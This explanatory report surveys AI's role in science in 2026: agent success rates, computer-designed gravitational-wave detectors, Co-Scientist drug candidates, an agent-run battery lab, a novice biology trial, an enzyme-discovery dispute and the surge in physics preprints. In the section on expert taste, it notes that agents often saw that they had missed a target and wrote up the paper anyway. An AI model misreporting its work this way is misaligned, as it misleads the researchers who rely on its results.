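| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are the shares of tasks completed without human help. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

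OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code. With the success rates above, agents would complete about 39% of them. If researchers learned what agents are good at and made half the tasks monitoring, the figure would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

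OpenAI is also evaluating its own product. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains that an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and that OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. If many of those cases were failures, the published success rates were too high. OpenAI has since updated the method. The post also reports that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

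The company did publish some unflattering results. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that researchers find the agents useful even though they fail at more than half of the longer tasks.

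METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

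## Designing and running experiments

ERA improved its programs by trying changes, scoring the results and keeping what helped. Physicists have designed experimental apparatus in much the same way, using a simulator to score each design. Language models can also propose experiments for people to carry out, and in a few laboratories they choose the next experiment themselves and send it to robots.

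### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in spacetime by sending laser beams along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Physicists spent decades on its design. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a computer to search for layouts that people had not tried.

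A program can easily make a mirror slightly more reflective and check whether the detector improves, but it can't add a whole mirror gradually. Krenn and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with adjustable settings. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can gradually remove a mirror by making it more transparent. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 settings, and different values turn it into different detectors.

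The program started with thousands of grids, many with random settings, and adjusted them to increase the simulated sensitivity. The physicists limited the arm length, mirror mass and laser power to keep the designs feasible. When the simulator checked too few frequencies, the program produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at those frequencies. Such a detector scores well but would miss most of a real signal, so the physicists checked 100 frequencies for each target.

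The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on one processor. It found at least 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade, in simulation. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's own settings for each target, so a design could beat it only by having a better layout. The best design for observing neutron stars just after they merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. It could therefore detect these events 4.1 times as far away, which means covering about 69 times the volume of space.

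### How experts made sense of the designs

The raw designs were full of unnecessary parts. Rana Adhikari, who had led LIGO's detector optimisation team, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not understand the designs. Software removed the parts that had little effect, and the physicists simplified three designs further by hand. They gave up half the neutron-star detector's sensitivity for a simpler layout, which cuts the volume it can observe to an eighth.

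Adhikari's team then took months to work out why one of the designs performed so well. It sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. Adhikari says he would have called this ridiculous if a student had suggested it. The team eventually realised that the ring probably reduces quantum noise using a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally.

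The physicists also had to look for problems that the score did not measure. The main comparison included quantum and laser noise, but not the noise from heat in the mirror coatings. When they calculated this thermal noise, it was too high in the designs with very short distances between mirrors. They raised the minimum distance from 10 centimetres to five metres and ran the optimisation again. The longer distance widens the beam on the mirrors, which reduces the noise. The all-purpose detector would still need better coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies.

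Smidt writes that the new detectors face major hurdles in cost, engineering and implementation. Adhikari estimates a smaller practical benefit than the simulations showed. He thinks LIGO would have been 10–15% more sensitive if its builders had known about these ideas, which would have let it observe a third to a half more space.

A tabletop experiment is much easier to try. Another of Krenn's programs, PyTheus, looked for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, meaning that they would share a single quantum state. The layout it found was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team confirmed the design with a separate mathematical analysis. In December 2024, physicists in Nanjing built the experiment, and it worked.

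Krenn and colleagues say this kind of search needs an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear definition of success. Biologists usually lack a simulator good enough to predict whether a drug will work, so they need other ways to choose what to test.

### Language models that propose experiments

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that suggests hypotheses and experiments. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several agents based on Gemini models search the literature, propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The ratings of the top ideas rise as the system runs, but the system assigns those ratings itself.

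Human experts rated Co-Scientist's proposals for 11 research goals they had set. The proposals averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, the highest scores among the four AI systems compared. However, when the experts ranked the systems from best (1) to worst (4), Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

Laboratory tests provide better evidence. Gottweis and colleagues used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 candidates to test on leukaemia cells, and three reduced the cells' survival. Each of the three already had some supporting evidence, so none was a new idea. One of them, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial with patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment.

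In the next, harder test, Co-Scientist had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without feedback from experts. Experts then chose the top three for testing, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration needed for half the maximum effect on each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
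|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A useful leukaemia drug should affect leukaemia cells at a much lower dose than other cells. KIRA6 affected one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, at one-eighteenth of the dose that affected non-leukaemia cells. But two other leukaemia lines, HL-60 and MOLM-13, needed about five and ten times the non-leukaemia dose, so the drug looks promising for only some forms of the disease, at best.

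Success rates of three in five and one in three are encouraging, but the samples are small and experts chose which candidates to test. The results also don't show how well the oncologists would have done with their own ideas. According to Nature Asia, the developers of Co-Scientist and of a similar system, Robin, both say a scientist would always be involved.

Another group tested Co-Scientist on a question they had already answered but not yet published. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread among so many species of bacteria. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to get into different hosts, which matched the researchers' finding. As with Lupsasca's black-hole equation, the people asking already knew that the question had a good answer.

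Newer models have done well at a more specific design task. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed small proteins to attach to 15 target proteins and succeeded for 14 of them. Depending on the setup, 22–35% of the designs attached to their target, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. The comparison is rough because some targets are harder than others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks.

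### A laboratory run by language-model agents

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) let agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 choose most of the experiments in a robotic laboratory. The goal was to find solid battery materials that lithium ions can move through easily. The candidates were compounds of lithium, chlorine and other metals with a crystal structure called spinel. Many such compounds react with traces of water, so the robots work inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen. They weigh and mix powders, heat them in a furnace and grind the product. X-rays then show which crystal structures have formed, and an electrical test measures how easily the ions move.

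The campaign produced 352 samples in 53 days. People and agents divided the decisions as follows:

| Decision or task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of material, the 21 metal compounds and the criteria for success | People |
| Designing the first 77 samples and 12 later ones | People |
| Choosing the composition of the other 263 samples | Agents |
| Setting the furnace temperature for those 263 samples | One of the agents for its own samples; a fixed formula for the rest |
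| Sealing samples for the X-ray measurement | People, by hand |

One agent looked for odd results, suggested an explanation and designed an experiment to test it. Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to new compositions. After 289 samples, the researchers added a statistical model that gave the pattern-finding agent 40 promising compositions to choose from.

For example, the first agent worked on an iron compound. Replacing some of the iron with indium had more than doubled the compound's conductivity, the measure of how easily ions move. The agent considered two explanations. The change might have left gaps in the crystal where lithium was missing, or the sample might contain an undetected indium compound. To distinguish between them, the agent designed a sample with the same shortage of lithium but no indium. Its conductivity was nearly four times that of the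 original compound, which suggested that the gaps were responsible. The pattern-finding agent then tried the same approach on a manganese compound and raised its conductivity about 30-fold.

Researchers had already reported a similar manganese compound. Fei and colleagues say the agents rediscovered it by reasoning from the results. That is plausible, but GPT-5 could also have recalled something from the literature. About a fifth of the claims the agents made to justify their experiments relied on outside knowledge.

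In another case, the first agent detected signs of an incomplete reaction in a human-designed sample and raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 °C to 550 °C. A slightly different composition then reached a conductivity of 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre, about three times that of the original sample.

A sample counted as a success if its conductivity was above 0.05 and it was more than 80% spinel by weight, without strong signs of an unidentified substance. None of the 77 initial samples succeeded, but people had designed them partly to test the equipment and provide data for the agents, so they are not a fair test of human skill. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded, as did four of their last 75. Fei and colleagues describe this as a roughly fourfold improvement, but it is weak evidence that the agents got better. Five successes divided at random between the two groups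 would split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time.

The agents also failed to solve one of the main problems, an impurity in a compound containing manganese, iron, yttrium and indium. The compound conducted ions well, but 15–30% of the sample had a different crystal structure. The agents repeatedly tried to remove this impurity without losing the conductivity and never fully succeeded, so the impurity may have been what conducted the ions. They also often attributed differences in conductivity to the arrangement of metal atoms in the crystal, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

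In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) used agents to make thin films of a lithium cobalt compound. They had the agents test conditions expected to fail as well as conditions expected to work. This helps prevent the circular self-checking seen in whole research projects, because experimental results can show that a prediction was wrong. After 18 experiments, the agents found that good crystals form at 650–690 °C. The problem was much smaller than the search for battery materials, and the result comes from a single series of experiments.

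### Apparatus, cost and safety

The two Berkeley furnaces took an average of 21 hours per cycle, and a faster model would not have sped them up. Each could hold up to six samples, but only if all of them needed the same heating. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated the whole process, but kept some manual steps because of cost, reliability and flexibility.

These constraints are much greater in large experiments. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among more than 20 physicists who use AI in their research. They concluded that progress in physics depends mostly on designing, building and running large experiments, and is not held up by a lack of ideas. People still have to fund and build the machines. Smidt adds that a researcher may get only a few hours on an X-ray source, and that time on instruments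 such as LIGO is too valuable to risk on untested methods.

Mistakes can also be dangerous. For example, a person or machine that followed GPT-6 Astra's unsafe advice on metal 3D printing could cause damage. Fei and colleagues' robotic laboratory limits such risks because the agents can choose only compositions and, in some cases, temperatures.

### A trial with 153 novices

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down. For example, a biologist may recognise unhealthy cells by sight without being able to explain exactly how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with such work. The researchers were concerned about biosecurity, so the tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

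The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles.

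Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

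The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

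Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. But a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the difficulties. More than half the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. The models were less helpful with assembling DNA, partly because they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of knowledge and analysis, which a better model might avoid.

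The trial tested novices and older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An experienced biologist would be better at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of what such a person could do with a model from late 2026.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that researchers prompted about 950 Claude agents to search a huge DNA database. The search took 21 hours. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that an agent spotted repeated DNA sequences "by eye", which led to a previously undescribed enzyme system. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an odd pattern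 in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the agents made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how new and how independent the discovery was. He said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it for their research. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

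In *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If that is correct, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by either of the two most obvious routes. Anthropic's response does not answer Mestre's point about human guidance, which outsiders could assess only by seeing the prompts and logs.

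The two groups may have found the same thing independently, as happens fairly often in science. But if Mestre is right about the match, people had already found the system, and Anthropic can claim at most that it rediscovered the system independently and announced it first. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do or whether they would be useful, and finding out will take laboratory experiments.

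## What AI has changed in scientists' work and training

The enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found still needs laboratory tests, and many scientists report similar delays in their own work. AI helps them produce ideas and calculations quickly, but they then have to wait for someone to test the ideas.

### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half said they used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. A scientist who still works 40 hours a week would do about 47 hours' worth of work, roughly 17% more than before.

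About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the number it comes up with from ten to 15, its backlog grows by five a month, even though testing is no slower. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with bench work than with other work. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer research questions.

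Google ran the study with Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. All three of the study's leaders work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists. The seven hours are only the scientists' own estimate. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) adds that researchers lose some of the gains to checking the AI's work. Bias is a poor explanation for the growing backlogs because they are less flattering to Google, but a backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses staff or funding.

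Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When looking for a research direction, scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose one, but when they had a specific question, they usually supplied their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

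OpenAI studied scientists who had all joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably use AI more than their colleagues do. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work needed more expertise. They may have checked other answers on paper or in their own code, which the chat records would not show.

### Why faster calculation leaves most of the work

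A large speedup in one task can have a modest effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 70 days of calculation. If AI makes the calculation ten times faster, it takes seven days. The other 30 days stay the same, so the project takes 37 days and is about 2.7 times faster. The work that AI did not speed up now takes 81% of the time.

If the physicist needs ten extra days to check the AI's calculation, the total rises to 47 days and the speedup falls to 2.1. The table, which excludes checking time, shows how much the speedup depends on calculation's share of the project.

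| Calculation as a share of the project | Speedup if calculation is 10 times faster | Speedup if calculation takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Physicists' projects can fall anywhere in this table. Schwartz chose a problem with a known method, so calculation was most of the job, and he estimated a tenfold speedup. Huxiu quotes Daniel Harlow, who studies black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, as saying that by the time he can start calculating, he may have done 95% of the work. That would put his projects in the top row. The average saving in the Google survey is also closer to the top of the table. Speeding up about a sixth of a scientist's work tenfold would produce that saving.

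The arithmetic assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, which isn't always true. Emil Martinec, a string theorist, wrote in a comment on Peter Woit's *HEP-TH and AI* (2026) that Claude makes mistakes "an order of magnitude faster than I can". He was half joking, but he meant that with Claude he can try many more possibilities and concentrate on the most promising ones. Calculation then helps him choose a direction, which is part of the work that the table treats as fixed.

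### How physicists use the models

Andreas Karch keeps AI agents running around the clock. He now also sends GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers every day to look for mistakes like the one it found in his TheoPhysEval solution. He told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on nearly every paper. Some of these may be minor or wrong because, as Huxiu points out, a model asked to find faults will always find some.

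Schwartz has expanded his use of AI since his first project with Claude. During an interview in October 2026, he counted 20 sessions running on his computer, according to Huxiu. Each was working on a different problem with 10 to 20 agents, for a total of 200 to 400. If every problem needed as much supervision as the C-parameter calculation, the 20 would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours of his time, or more than half a working year. He must therefore be spending less time on each, either because newer models need less help or because he checks less of their work.

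Other leading theorists use AI more sparingly. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, whose work underlies much modern research on quantum gravity, thanked OpenAI models in two papers in 2026. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses them to search the literature and do some calculations, and that more and more physicists find them helpful with calculations that used to be too long. These acknowledgements don't show how much of the results depended on the models.

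For some physicists, the main benefit is learning. In another comment on Woit's post, Chethan Krishnan wrote that he used to talk himself out of ideas that led too far from his own specialty, but does so less often now that he can learn the basics from AI. He also uses AI for first drafts, but was less impressed with its writing, which he has to edit heavily where it matters. Martinec praised Claude's numerical work but said it had no physical intuition and, without guidance, got lost in long chains of reasoning. Both wrote in summer 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

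Some physicists avoid AI models. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a New York Times article in Russian translation, reports that some do not want to train the models by using them. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department and leads work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), she objects that the companies trained their models on other people's writing without proper credit. But she welcomes AI that helps tune the many settings of her experiment, which searches for a rare change of one particle into another.

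AI has also made some physicists more secretive. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, told Chang that she feels an urgent need to finish her current work before an AI does. She says little about it in public in case someone puts the idea into a model and publishes first. Karch has noticed the same caution, which arises because a colleague who hears an idea can immediately set agents to work on it.

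### The rise in high-energy theory papers

Physicists usually post a paper on arXiv, a free online repository, before a journal reviews it. Huxiu reports that arXiv's section for high-energy theory, hep-th, received about 30% more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The section's annual growth had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years.

Earlier, in February 2026, Woit, a longtime critic of string theory who teaches at Columbia University, wrote in *Looks Like it is Happening…* that submissions to the same section had nearly doubled. This was badly wrong because he had searched by the date of each paper's latest version. That search counts a paper posted in March 2024 and revised in January 2026 only in the later month, so it overcounts recent submissions and undercounts older ones.

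A reader pointed out the mistake, and Woit published new counts by original submission date. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, describes having Claude Code repeat the searches both ways. Woit's figures show how much the choice of date matters:

| Period | Growth by latest version | Growth by original date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 53% | 5% |
| January 2026 | 73% | 13% |
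| 1–15 February 2026 | 74% | 13% |

All of these figures compare with the same period a year earlier. The real increase was modest at first but grew quickly. Using original dates, Woit later found that submissions were about a third higher over three months in mid-2026, and 49% higher in August. If submissions grew at the January rate in March and April, and at the August rate in September and October, the average increase over the ten months would be about 30%. The reported figure is therefore consistent with Woit's separate counts.

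Proving that AI caused the increase is harder. The number of physicists also grows, but too slowly to explain such a sudden change. Woit found that relatively few of the papers include an open statement that they depend on AI results. In mathematics, disclosure is becoming more common. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of that rise may come from changing disclosure habits, but it happened in the same months as the jump in physics papers.

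Journals in many fields face the same pressure. Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, a manuscript system for journals, reports that submissions rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026, after growing 17% a year earlier.

### Quality and refereeing

Nobody has measured whether the additional hep-th papers are good, partly because there are too many to read. According to Huxiu, Schwartz thinks many are poorly written but the science in them is probably solid. Woit skimmed the August papers and saw no sign that they were better or more interesting, if anything the opposite. Neither opinion is neutral, since Schwartz is an enthusiastic user of AI and Woit already had a low opinion of the field.

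In a comment on Woit's February post, Kevin Zhou, who skims everything in his small specialty in particle physics, wrote that the papers he recognised as poor AI products went from about one a month to one a week during 2025. They explained fluently why a new idea mattered, but the logic was missing from the middle, where the idea had to be justified. He thought good physicists could use AI to write good papers by choosing good problems and giving frequent feedback, while others could use it to produce mediocre ones. His journal club was struggling to find papers worth discussing, and some senior colleagues told him they no longer read arXiv.

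Zhou could judge these papers because he knows the subject. Automatic detection is less reliable. Woit ran a paragraph from a suspicious hep-th paper through an AI detector, which gave an 84% probability that AI had written it. But another physicist, Alessandro Strumia, replied that many authors use AI only to correct their English, so a high score is weak evidence of who did the physics.

The paper Woit tested had already appeared in a journal, *Nuclear Physics B*. A commenter said that arXiv's moderators will reconsider a rejected paper once a reputable journal has accepted it. This gives anyone with a weak paper a reason to submit it to a journal first, and journal referees are already receiving more manuscripts.

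arXiv has tightened its rules. In May 2026, Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious AI output. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have risen, and that the number of papers held back for review has risen even faster. In October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, it received about 40,400 submissions in September 2026, compared with 9,900 in the same month ten years earlier.

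Those rules can reduce the number of papers, but they don't separate correct calculations from wrong ones. Journals could use AI to help referee papers, but Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, describes a preprint in which different models reviewed the same papers and their recommendations varied by a factor of six. If an editor relied on one model, many decisions would depend on which model it was.

### A student's first calculation

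Theory students often begin research by changing someone else's finished calculation. Chandra and colleagues explain that this makes students survey the literature and master the techniques. A student working on the Page-time problem, for example, would learn the physics and the numerical methods, and finish with a small result of their own.

GPT-6 Astra solved that problem for less than two dollars. Chandra and colleagues conclude that supervisors should no longer give such problems to beginners unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem, not to obtain the answer. Students still learn as much from the exercise as before, but a student who spends months on it now produces a result that the supervisor could get in an afternoon, and that result is much weaker evidence of the student's ability.

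That second loss matters because physics has long used problem-solving to select people. Chandra and colleagues mention competitions such as the Physics Olympiad, graduate admission exams and later qualifying exams. Raju himself competed in the International Physics Olympiad, and his talent for such problems led him into the field.

Karch would keep the routine exercises. Huxiu quotes him as saying that after enough of these mechanical problems, a student suddenly understands the concepts behind them. He does not see how young physicists could skip that step. Schwartz's project supports him to some extent, because spotting Claude's wrong jet function took years of experience with such calculations. That shows the traditional training works, but a different one might work too. To find out, someone would have to compare students who did the calculations by hand with students who supervised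 an agent.

AI can also help students learn. Another physicist who commented on Woit's post, Moshe, said that it can turn a highly mathematical subject into explicit examples, so newcomers don't have to master the specialists' language first. An anonymous commenter cautioned that ChatGPT's explanations seemed shallow on subjects the commenter understood and knowledgeable on those the commenter did not. A beginner understands few subjects well enough to notice when an explanation is shallow.

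Igor Klebanov, a professor at Princeton, told Chang that his students talk to AI practically round the clock and are too excited to sleep well. Michael Brenner of Harvard said he wished he were a graduate student now, though he also leads AI research for science at Google.

Emre Onur Kahya, the physicist who reported that Claude had recreated his thesis, was less cheerful and asked what academic toil would mean from now on. Huxiu adds that Claude also found mistakes in his original calculation, which had taken him a year by hand, though they did not change the conclusion.

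### Places for students and access to computing

Raju has stopped taking new PhD students for now because he first wants to see what they would face, according to a Chinese article in Huxiu based on Kagan-Kans's interviews. This report is second-hand and concerns one supervisor, so it does not show that physics departments in general are admitting fewer students.

The evidence on jobs is also anecdotal. Huxiu reports that some students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems that data companies use to train AI. Karch calls this good extra money but not a career, and notes that it comes without health insurance. In mathematics, Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, asks in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026) that job advertisements in the current hiring round name the activities hiring committees think will remain valuable, and that the committees reward those activities.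 Until they do, students have to guess whether another published calculation will still count for much.

Access to computing may also affect who can do competitive research. Theoretical physics has traditionally needed little money compared with experiments, and Chandra and colleagues say this had an equalising effect. A problem from their test costs a few dollars, which almost any department can afford, but each route to the nine-loop amplitude cost at least $1,000. Theorists in poorer institutions may not have the budget to run many agents and discard the failures.

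AI companies already cover these costs for some physicists, as OpenAI does for Karch. Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more tokens and gave him some when he said he would have to try it to find out. Google has offered 10,000 scientists six months of free access to its top agent service, according to Torres. This support lets scientists try expensive methods, but the best-known physicists may get the most. It also makes it hard to tell how much scientists would use AI if they had to pay for it themselves.

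## The dispute over replacing specialists

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI may soon do most of theoretical physics. The company has given Schwartz tokens for his experiments. Kaplan was a theorist until 2019, and as a graduate student at Harvard he worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed on scattering amplitudes, the subject of the gluon and nine-loop results. In January 2026 he gave a probability and a date for this prediction, and other physicists soon replied.

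### Replacement within a few years

In *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, Wolchover (2026) asked particle physicists about their field's future, given that the LHC has found nothing beyond the 25 particles of the existing theory. Kaplan considered the question almost irrelevant, because he expected AI to be building any collider still ten years away. He gave a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years (by early 2028 or 2029). In that case, AI would write papers as good as Arkani-Hamed's or Edward Witten's "pretty autonomously".

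In the abstract of an earlier talk at CERN, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Kaplan (2024) called it plausible that AI would be better than people at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. His newer forecast is similar, but the predicted date is a year or two sooner and he gives a probability.

The argument for replacing specialists rests on how quickly AI is improving. In a talk at the Perimeter Institute, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*, Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown describes models as having gone "from preschooler to graduate student and beyond" in about five years (Brown, 2026). He then speculates about what happens to theoretical physics if the trend continues. Schwartz showed a slide in Denver that read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." Chua reports that Schwartz measured models by their number of parameters,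 the adjustable values inside them, which he said grows about tenfold each year. Schwartz added that people are not growing much smarter, and suggested that a theory of everything may be as far beyond humans as chess is beyond cats.

The results of 2026 mostly favour this side. In March Schwartz expected models to rival postdocs within about 12 months. By October GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the unpublished theory problems, and newer models were improving quickly on whole projects. The models' failures in the spring were therefore a poor guide to what models could do by the autumn. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) describes one such failure. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity.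 Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. That was before Astra and Opus 5.5 came out, so it is weak evidence of what they could do with the problem.

Schwartz's measure is poor, though. Tenfold growth each year for five years would multiply the number of parameters by 100,000, but nobody would call the resulting model 100,000 times as good at physics. The two sides dispute how the number of parameters relates to the quality of research. The test results are better evidence, but they cover only work that someone could mark, and progress there may not carry over to other work.

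It would also be hard to tell whether Kaplan's forecast had come true. Matt von Hippel, who set the nine-loop challenge, points out that physicists have no objective measure of a paper's quality. He suggests asking whether physicists would look forward to an AI's papers as they do to Witten's, and find them as clear, inspiring and free of mistakes. A stronger claim, that AI will "solve" physics in some number of years, has no such test. Thais and colleagues call this claim ill-defined because physics keeps producing new predictions and does not stop when someone explains a particular observation. They compare AI with the pocket calculator, which did not solve mathematics.

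Kaplan and Brown work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason for caution, but Kaplan's belief seems to predate his financial interest. He says he left physics because he already expected AI to advance faster than almost any field of science ever had. His critics have interests too. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc at CERN, told Wolchover that AI "is making people worse at physics". She has yet to find a permanent job in the field, which Kaplan expects to disappear.

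### Taste and changing course

Chandra and colleagues found that agents could do nearly all the calculations in their test, but they still think experts must set the direction. A physicist often discovers that a problem is too hard and looks for a simpler one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, agents are not good at this. When asked to propose new problems, agents also dwell on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues add that they can't quantify these impressions, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they are not making a claim about future AI.

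Chang's New York Times article says that when the project began, Raju was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind, where Netrapalli works, so they are not simply defending their own trade. The failures on whole projects also fit their account, since agents often noticed that they had missed a target and wrote up the paper anyway.

Solving a hard problem doesn't guarantee that physicists will care about the answer. Huxiu cites OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that underlies the strong force. The proof passed review, but physicists saw it as confirming something they had long taken for granted. A mathematician could reasonably consider it much more important.

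Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz at the Denver session, gave his personal view that asking good questions is the essence of physics and "at least so far, 100% our domain". He argued that physicists are at their best when their answer to a hard question differs from the consensus, which is the answer models give. Yet he and Schwartz independently predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

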